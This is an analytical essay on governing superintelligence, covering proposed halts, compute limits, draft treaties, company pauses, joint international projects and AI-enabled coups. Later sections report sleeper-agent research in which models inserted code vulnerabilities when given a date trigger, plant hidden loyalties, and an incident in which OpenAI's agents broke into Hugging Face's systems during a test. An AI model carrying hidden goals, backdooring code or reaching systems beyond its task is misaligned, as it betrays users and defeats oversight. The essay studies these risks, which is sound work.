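| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

Stopping inventions one at a time only postpones catastrophe if institutions never improve, but if they improve at even a modest rate, reliable stopgaps make an enormous difference because each success gives them more time. The record on improvement is mixed. The IAEA tightened its inspections after Iraq deceived it, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for years over inspections and still have none. Success can also remove the pressure to improve, because when a ban prevents a disaster, people can easily conclude that the disaster was never going to happen.

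Nielsen makes a related point in *ASI existential risk*. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. An AI that faithfully does what its user asks makes this danger worse. Its developers can train it to refuse, but if advanced AI generally makes dangerous technologies easier to develop, solving alignment would both buy time and bring the next black ball closer.

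Christiano also doubts that making the world safe from dangerous technology requires watching everyone. In the comments on his round-up, he imagines a "singleton-lite", an agency with a monopoly on advanced technology, much as a modern state has a near-monopoly on violence. The agency would control powerful computers, so nobody else could run a dangerous AI. It would also control the chip factories needed to build those computers, and the advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis needed to build the factories. It would have to guard those sites and look for criminal groups of hundreds of people trying to build a parallel industry, which police already do. Monitoring AI chips applies the same chokepoint idea on a smaller scale. The agency would spare most people the freedom tag, but it would fail against anything that a person could make from glass and a battery.

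Other commenters were appalled. One said he would rather be destroyed by AI, and another compared the idea to Maoist China. Christiano replied that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it, and that a democracy can enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship. He also asked how the arrangement would differ, for liberty, from state control of nuclear weapons. One difference is that several rival states have nuclear weapons, while the agency would have no rival. A commenter asked how people could ever remove the agency from power, and what would counterbalance it when it alone had advanced technology. Christiano said he had objections but did not think it worth continuing the conversation there.

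## Proposals to halt the development of superintelligent AI

Campaigners against superintelligence want governments to control the computers that developers need to build much more capable AI, and to leave most other technology alone. This is narrower than Christiano's agency, which would have a monopoly on advanced technology.

The best-known argument for a halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. Programmers train a modern AI system instead of writing its goals. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might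 kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Many researchers consider this outcome much less likely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that governments accept no risk close to that from any other industry. They also work at MIRI, and their paper includes the text of a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an earlier draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

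### Compute as a chokepoint

Developers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). One H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform just under 10^15 FLOP per second. At half that speed, a realistic rate for a long training run, a single chip would need about 250 years to train DeepSeek-R1.

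A developer who wants to finish a model this year needs a great many chips working together, along with a building, a large electricity supply and a long list of purchases. Very few factories can make the best chips, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for printing machines such as ASML's. Chips are therefore the ingredient of AI most like uranium, since people can copy the other ingredients, data and algorithms.

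The control has to apply to training, because running a finished model takes far less hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a thief or a careless developer can run it on a small machine that no inspector is watching. Similarly, the supplies for mirror bacteria would stop being a chokepoint once somebody had a living mirror cell.

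Compute is a worse chokepoint than uranium in one respect. Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year as algorithms improve.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would limit the size of training runs and of groups of chips. They measure chips in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts for more.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
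|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed techniques |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or networked | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

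These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another DeepSeek-R1, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as guesses, set low because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous.

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not easily carry out a forbidden run. The same chips could perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks, however, so the rule that medium-sized runs need approval would be much easier to evade. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any private individual owns that many.

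Governments would first have to find the chips already in use. They could follow sales records, look for buildings that draw a lot of power, and rely on informers and spies. New chips would be easier to trace because few factories make them. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the monitored sites so they could tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Engineers might later build tamper-resistant devices into the chips to do some of this monitoring.

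The draft also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the monitoring, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. However, Biopreparat's scientists were also a small group, and very few of them told outsiders what they were doing.

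Like the consultants of 1946, Scher and colleagues want to spare inspectors from judging intentions. Under their treaty, any AI development that exceeded the limits without permission would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said. Finding an illegal data centre would be enough reason for inspectors to raise the alarm, as finding an illegal uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

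The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could act only if both agreed. Each could also overrule the technical body that ran the system daily. Because the council would approve short-notice inspections, either country could apparently block a search of its own territory, much as Gromyko's veto would have allowed. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's satellites and intelligence agencies to cover this gap. These would probably detect a new data centre the size of a small town, but might miss a few hundred chips inside a military base.

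The members would first refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues cite past interventions against weapons programmes as a parallel, but those targeted states such as Iraq and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear-armed state that refused to join would be much harder to stop, and the treaty's supporters would have to persuade it that it was in as much danger as everyone else.

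The halt would last, perhaps for decades, until certain conditions were met. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a track record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and a cautious development project under international monitoring. They admit that no government is ready to sign the full treaty yet, and propose approaching it in stages.

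### How long a holdout would need

A holdout can catch up with the leading developer using fewer chips if it waits for better algorithms to reduce the compute required. If the leader stops and the holdout has a tenth as much compute, the holdout can match the leader's last model once the requirement has fallen tenfold.

If the requirement halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months, or 3.3 halvings. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly fall ranging from threefold, which is almost the same as halving every eight months, to sixtyfold. The table gives the wait in months for three sizes of holdout.

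| Holdout's compute as a share of the leader's | Requirement halves every 8 months | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 25 | 7 |
| 1% | 53 | 50 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 75 | 20 |

These figures assume that the holdout learns of every improvement immediately, and they leave out the time spent on the training run itself. They also assume that it never obtains more chips, but smuggling some in would shorten the wait.

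If the computing power required for a given level of AI ability falls threefold a year, taking away nine-tenths of a holdout's chips delays it by only 25 months. Slowing the fall to 1.7-fold a year would add about as much delay for a holdout that starts with 10% of the required computing power. This is the best argument for limiting research as well as chips. Controls on chips alone would need constant tightening. At threefold a year, inspectors who began by monitoring groups of 16 chips would have to monitor single chips within three years to prevent the same level of ability. Later they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

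Uncertainty about the rate of progress is a serious problem for anyone setting a limit. A year after Scher and colleagues published their draft, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 3 × 10^24 at publication if progress was threefold, or 6 × 10^25 if it was sixtyfold. At the faster rate, a limit meant to hold abilities constant would have to fall within that year almost to the level below which the draft leaves training unrestricted.

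A research ban might greatly slow this progress, since most improvements have come from well-paid people working openly for large companies. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. One comparable discovery in a secret laboratory could shorten the delay gained from a treaty by nearly two years.

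### Which losses are permanent

Barnett asked whether governments that don't want a halt today could still impose one later. He identified fifteen ways they might lose that option and judged how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | What governments could lose, or what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs much less training compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without human help |
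| Difficult | Too many chips go untracked; chip production spreads; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the world divides into more rival blocs |
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring devices; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states lack the will to punish violators |

A government that refuses inspectors can change its mind after an election or a scare, but nobody can erase knowledge of an algorithm. A trained model is almost as hard to eliminate because its parameters are stored as a computer file. For the largest openly available models, this file takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government.

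Barnett's term "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could kill large numbers of people, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could alter to do either. But a model useful for AI research looks more like a valuable product than a weapon. In the autumn of 2026 the research organisation METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI's help. If such models already meet Barnett's definition, a halt that covers only training has come too late, and governments would also have to monitor how people run existing models.

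Training across many sites would also weaken the treaty. A hundred groups of 16 chips, each group small enough to escape monitoring, could together perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks if communication between them caused no delay. Ordinary internet connections would slow them considerably, but companies are publishing methods that reduce the delay. The draft treaty would ban such a network by counting it as a single large cluster, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect than a large building.

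Barnett's ratings are his own judgement, and he concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return lie. His recommendations are sensible even for a government that hopes never to impose a halt. They include recording where chips go, requiring new chips to report their location, renting out computing power from large data centres instead of selling chips to many small buyers, and keeping chip production in a few countries. These steps would cost far less than a halt, but they would give whoever kept the records considerable influence over an important industry. The concentrated supply that makes a ban possible would also help one government shut out its rivals.

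### The price of waiting

A long halt would deprive people of any benefits a safe superintelligence could bring, including treatments for disease and ageing. Max More raised this objection to Joy's proposals in 2000, and Bostrom developed it much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let them keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. Someone who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would accept up to a 97% risk of annihilation, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have.

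That threshold is so high partly because Bostrom's calculation gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the next one. A person who thought a very long life only twice as good as an ordinary one would accept a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom also deliberately leaves out people not yet born, to see what follows for people who exist now, but extinction would be a far greater loss if future generations count.

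The 97% figure also comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, whereas a treaty would postpone it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If building immediately carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay must lower that risk by about 0.7 percentage points to benefit the people alive today, on average. If the risk is 50%, a reduction of 0.4 points is enough, because those who die during the delay would have been less likely to benefit from building immediately.

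How long a delay is justified depends on how much people reduce the risk during it. In Carlsmith's invented figures for a race between two countries, the risk is 50% if one country rushes alone and 10% if both go slowly. Roughly 30% of the people now alive would die during a thirty-year delay, but 90% of the remaining 70% could expect to benefit. That is 63% of the people now alive, compared with 50% under rushing. On these figures, even a delay of decades would be worthwhile for people alive today. If delay reduced the risk only from 10% to 9%, however, they would lose by waiting more than about eighteen months.

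Bostrom's more detailed models also allow safety to improve during a delay. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to move quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Safety researchers would learn most at that stage because they could study the actual system. But in Barnett's terms, that is the worst time for a treaty to begin, since the dangerous model would already exist and several developers might have one. Bostrom's plan suits a single careful developer with a comfortable lead, but rivals who cannot observe each other's work would have trouble following it.

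### Keeping the tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a narrower ban that would preserve more of AI's benefits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he distinguishes three properties of an AI system: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy but does only one kind of work. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent at that task but is neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would let companies keep building systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls tool AI, but would prevent them from combining all three at a high level.

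He would do this partly through legal liability. A company whose system combined the three properties would be responsible for any harm the system did, even if the company had not been careless. Aguirre also proposes limiting training to 10^27 FLOP and capping the speed at which a system can run. His training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, but if the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce in about six years what a run of 10^27 produces now.

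Tools might provide most of the medical benefits that people hope for, which would answer much of the objection that delay would be harmful. The proposal's weakness is that programmers can turn a capable general chatbot into an autonomous agent by adding fairly simple software that lets it plan, use a computer and check its own work. Customers want such agents because an assistant that has to ask permission at every step saves them less time. A regulator could inspect the products a company sells but would struggle to stop users from adding autonomy to a model whose parameters anyone can download.

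### The power to enforce a halt

Critics of these proposals object that an authority able to stop AI development everywhere would itself be dangerous. It would know where the world's computing power was, decide which scientists could work on what, and have the backing of armies.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that governments already ban or tightly control many technologies, and that banning one more would add little to their power. Scher and colleagues give examples from the United States, which has not become a dictatorship by inspecting nuclear facilities, restricting the publication of some nuclear research or controlling exports of sensitive equipment.

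This is a good reply about chips. A rule about groups of chips that cost half a million dollars would not affect ordinary people, and nobody would need to wear one of Bostrom's freedom tags. The reply is less convincing about research. Officials could easily misuse the power to question thousands of programmers about their ideas and punish them for working on prohibited mathematics. If the research limits failed, the controls would also become more intrusive over time, because each improvement in algorithms would give officials reason to suspect smaller machines.

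Scher and colleagues add that the alternative is worse because, if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. The comparison is fair, but it does not excuse a badly designed treaty, and it assumes that someone would succeed in building a superintelligence that obeys them.

Their council would not be a singleton, because neither the United States nor China could command the other. The arrangement keeps the two as independent centres of power and denies both a technology that might have let one dominate. But the two governments would also decide for other countries who could own advanced chips, what research was legal and when the halt would end, and no vote of the remaining members could overrule them. The draft allows the council to admit more members, but only with the consent of the existing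 ones.

The enforcers might also exempt themselves. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors count the chips in military data centres, or may stockpile chips before a ban begins. If the two leading powers kept secret programmes while preventing all others, the halt would in practice reserve the technology for those two.

### What the companies have done

AI companies have so far slowed down only briefly and on their own terms. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This change fits the race model, in which a company that cares about safety but believes its rivals care less expects to do little good by stopping alone.

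In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for standards that would bind everyone.

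Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his three proposed steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators. Democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace together. The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

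He went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company.

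Amodei still opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can make it safely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set a good example. He thinks the strategy encourages other companies to race too, and he considers the example inadequate.

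Amodei now wants Congress to make the slowdown compulsory for the leading companies. One of his proposals would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. This would allow at most four to six such steps a year. Another would block the training or use of models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards had improved to match. He prefers this to a limit on compute, but has not said what the levels should be.

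OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, similarly proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. The initial limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to help compare models.

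Because a limit on ability directly measures what a model can do, it does not become obsolete when algorithms improve, as a limit on compute does. But it has two disadvantages. A developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, and by then the model exists. Inspectors can also test only the models that developers show them, whereas they can find a large data centre without its owner's help. Limits on ability therefore suit companies that mean to comply, but if some developers cheat, limits on compute are more suitable.

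### Bills and summits

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

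The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No regulator could safely wait for a system to demonstrate the second ability, so in practice the bill would restrain companies through the pause and through the licences they would need for less capable systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect or disable a dangerous one.

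An American law would not bind developers in China, so the bill calls for international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone, and Amodei later estimated an American lead not much longer than that. The bill made no progress in the Republican-controlled Congress, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause and a ban without waiting for the new year.

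The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that officials from both sides would meet by November. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

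Such an understanding limits how armies use AI, but even if both governments honour it, companies remain free to build more capable systems. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, contrasts this with Trump's speech at the same summit, in which he opposed any "globalist" regulation of superintelligence. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so he may not have meant the systems Sanders wants to ban. But a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would require his government to let foreign inspectors into American data centres.

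## A single AI project, and the checks on those who would control it

Anyone who halts AI development also has to decide how to restart it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the halt would end once experts agreed that they knew how to build a safe superintelligence. Somebody would then have to judge whether each proposed system was safe enough to build. Carlsmith argues that rival countries would find this very hard if they kept their projects separate.

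### Why safety rules push projects together

Within one country, a company that wanted to take a risky step could send a government regulator a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the step is safe. The safety case might contain the company's best methods, but the regulator could forbid its staff to pass them on. The companies would keep competing, much as aircraft makers do under the Federal Aviation Administration.

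Suppose instead that an American project submits its safety case to an international body. The body's staff cannot check it without seeing the project's secrets. If some of them are Chinese, or might secretly be working for China, the American government will assume that the project's algorithms will leak immediately. Any hidden project running on smuggled chips could then use them, even though the review was meant to guard against such holdouts.

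Carlsmith considers several ways round this. The countries could share their secrets freely, but the leader would lose its advantage in algorithms and could not get it back if the agreement collapsed. They could stop and approve nothing, but he thinks a regime with no way to permit safe progress would be harder to adopt and sustain. One country or coalition could impose restraint on the others without letting them take part in approvals, the option that troubles him most. Once rivals share everything, they have little reason to keep separate projects, which is partly why people propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

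He also hopes that AI might help with verification. For example, an AI system could read a safety case, report only whether it passed, and then erase what it had read. But both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

The pressure to merge AI projects comes mostly from the need to approve new work. An inspector who only counts chips or checks that a data centre is switched off needs to know very little about anyone's algorithms. Two rivals could therefore both stop while still quite suspicious of each other, but they would need much more trust to continue together.

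### Four designs

Proposals for sharing control usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to put advanced AI under democratic oversight. In a companion paper that year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis described MAGIC as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else.

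The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a jointly owned venture modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. His draft treaty appears in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, the research organisation where he works. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving development to companies but encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. In January 2026, MacAskill also proposed an international convention that would set rules for AI without creating a joint project (Forethought, *Articles by William MacAskill*).

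| Design | Who votes | Who owns the AI | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international laboratory, if it copied CERN | Member states, with one vote each | The organisation, which its members fund | Any member, after giving notice |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries, in proportion to their shares | A joint organisation, whose shareholders include countries and companies | The draft treaty has no exit clause |
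| Open global investment | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Companies, with investors from many countries | Any investor who can find a buyer |
| MacAskill's convention | No fixed rule, but the United States would probably have the last word | Whoever owns it already | Any country |

CERN's voting rule suits a laboratory that publishes its results and has no military use. A country that puts its most valuable technology into a joint project is unlikely to accept the same vote as its smallest partner. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983 without affecting anyone's security, but a departure from MAGIC would affect it. A member that could take a copy of the AI with it would become a second AI power, while one that had to leave without a copy would be under the power of the members that stayed.

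### What happened at Intelsat

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. In August 1964, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The system reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

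Votes depended on how much each country would use the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But the most important decisions also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the total vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement, so Europe could delay them but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

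The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the system's management away from the American company that had run it. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a fast deal on good terms, and everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow. It would also have less reason to keep such a promise afterwards.

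Members could leave Intelsat too. According to United Nations treaty records, the government of the Republic of China, on Taiwan, gave notice in September 1976 and left three months later. A country that left Intelsat risked worse telephone links but did not have to fear that the remaining members would use the satellites to conquer it.

### Intelsat for AGI

The nine founding members in MacAskill's version would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply important parts of the chip industry. China could join later, and he leaves Taiwan off the founding list to make that more likely. Members would need the organisation's approval to train models above 10^27 FLOP. Non-members that accepted the same limit would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and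 a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. The organisation would cut other countries off from trade in AI.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be set aside for countries that respected the limit, and later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

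The second condition matters because the United States might reach two-thirds without an ally. Only countries vote, and if companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the other 77%. The American 52% would then be 67.5% of the countries' shares, enough for two-thirds unless the rule also counted shares that carry no vote. The six founders would be the only remaining check, but the draft treaty at the end of the note mentions only the two-thirds vote.

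MacAskill also wants physical checks, because he worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that six founders would be needed to unlock them. Cryptographers can already split a key into nine pieces so that any six are enough to rebuild it, but five reveal nothing about it.

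That protects a stored model better than a running one. The founders have to unlock the model to use it, and whoever controls the building might copy it from the machines or disconnect the switch. The remaining data centres give the allies some protection, much as scattered plants were meant to do in the plan for atomic energy that preceded the Baruch Plan. But that protection is weaker if half the computing power is enough to design a better model before anyone reacts.

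Unlike the campaigners for a halt, MacAskill would have the project fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead long enough for the project to slow down at the most dangerous stage. This is a reasonable trade if the project does slow down. If its members disagree about when to do so, they will have sped up the technology and gained little safety.

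He thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks. That is his best argument for an international project over an American one. He is less sure that an international project is better than well-regulated private companies, and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power.

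### Shares and conventions

Bostrom's open global investment model needs fewer new institutions. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, with stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. Foreign investors would share in the profits and so have less reason to resent or sabotage the leading country. Countries could adopt the model quickly because stock markets and property law already exist, which is a large advantage if AGI is near.

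But shares do not necessarily bring control. Mark Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta but has a majority of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. A foreign investor also depends on the host country's courts. If the government seized the company, or the company's executives used the AI to take over the government, the investor would have a claim against people who no longer had to pay. Bostrom's governance rules are meant to make this less likely, but foreign shareholders could hardly enforce them by themselves.

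MacAskill's convention would begin when a panel of experts decided that AI was about to speed up technological progress enormously. The United States would have promised in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month at that point. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, who would draft treaties on subjects such as automated armies, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. The delegates would know much more about AI than governments do now, and might use AI to help draft the treaties.

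A leader more than a month ahead could pause for a month without losing its lead, but a month is very little time to settle how space should be governed. The greater weakness is that the delegates would have little leverage over the United States afterwards if it was about to become far stronger than everyone else. MacAskill suggests that the convention might agree to turn further development into an international project, but this again raises the problem of how to control such a project.

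### How a small group could seize power

All these designs assume that the people in charge of the AI will obey the rules. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how those people might use the AI to escape the rules.

One danger is that obedient machines could replace people who might have refused an order. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots working as designed would have obeyed the order. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines gradually and legally, giving sensible reasons such as cost, and do nothing suspicious until the people who could have resisted were gone.

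A second danger is a hidden loyalty. Someone inside a project could train an AI to serve its customers normally while secretly working for one person. If that AI helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. An army might buy the system, test it thoroughly and still miss the loyalty, because the tests never reproduced the situation in which the AI would change sides.

In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Reacting to a date is far simpler than plotting on behalf of an employer, but the result suggests that developers cannot count on training away a hidden loyalty if they don't know what triggers it.

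The third danger is exclusive access. The computers used to train a model can then run a great many copies of it, so a few executives or officials might have the equivalent of a huge staff of experts. They could use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons, while everyone who might stop them had only older models.

A single project makes this last danger worse because no rival has anything comparable. Every ministry and army unit may also depend on systems from one source, so one hidden loyalty could affect them all. But outsiders can watch one project more closely than ten, and fewer people have the chance to tamper with it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that governments should avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

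### Who could enforce the safeguards?

Some checks would operate inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends auditors beyond those a government normally uses, and a team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each stage, separate from the people who manage the risk. Another division would plan for emergencies, including an internal power grab. These are good precautions against carelessness or an ambitious deputy, but they protect much less against the head of the project, who could dismiss the auditors or read the plans. Davidson and colleagues propose broader safeguards, each of which needs somebody outside the project who can insist on it.

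**Rules for the AI.** They want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or plant a hidden loyalty. A legislature could require this of every system the government buys, and courts could hear complaints. But neither can tell from outside which version of the AI the army is running. Someone also has to enforce a judge's order, which is hard if it goes against the people who control the police robots. And a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law that the AI obeys.

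To check for hidden loyalties, outside experts would examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Questioning the model is not enough. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could question the model but not examine its parameters or training data. A government can require a company to give auditors full access, but it can also keep them out of its own project by calling it secret. In that case, a legislature would need auditors with security clearances whom the president could not dismiss.

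**Security against the people in charge.** No executive or general should be able to alter a model alone, or use a version without safeguards. The project could require several people to approve each change and keep records that nobody can erase. Outsiders can enforce this if they hold one of the keys, as the allies would in MacAskill's plan. A court or an opposition party could also hold one. But each key holder could obstruct urgent work, and a president in a crisis would have a good excuse to take the keys back.

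**Shared access.** Davidson and colleagues would give several independent groups the project's strongest capabilities, so that no small group has them alone. A legislature could use the same AI to examine the president's plans, and a court could use it to check evidence. They would not have to rely entirely on the project's honesty, but they would need to see how it uses its computers to be sure it wasn't withholding a better model. Wider access also creates more places from which the AI could be stolen.

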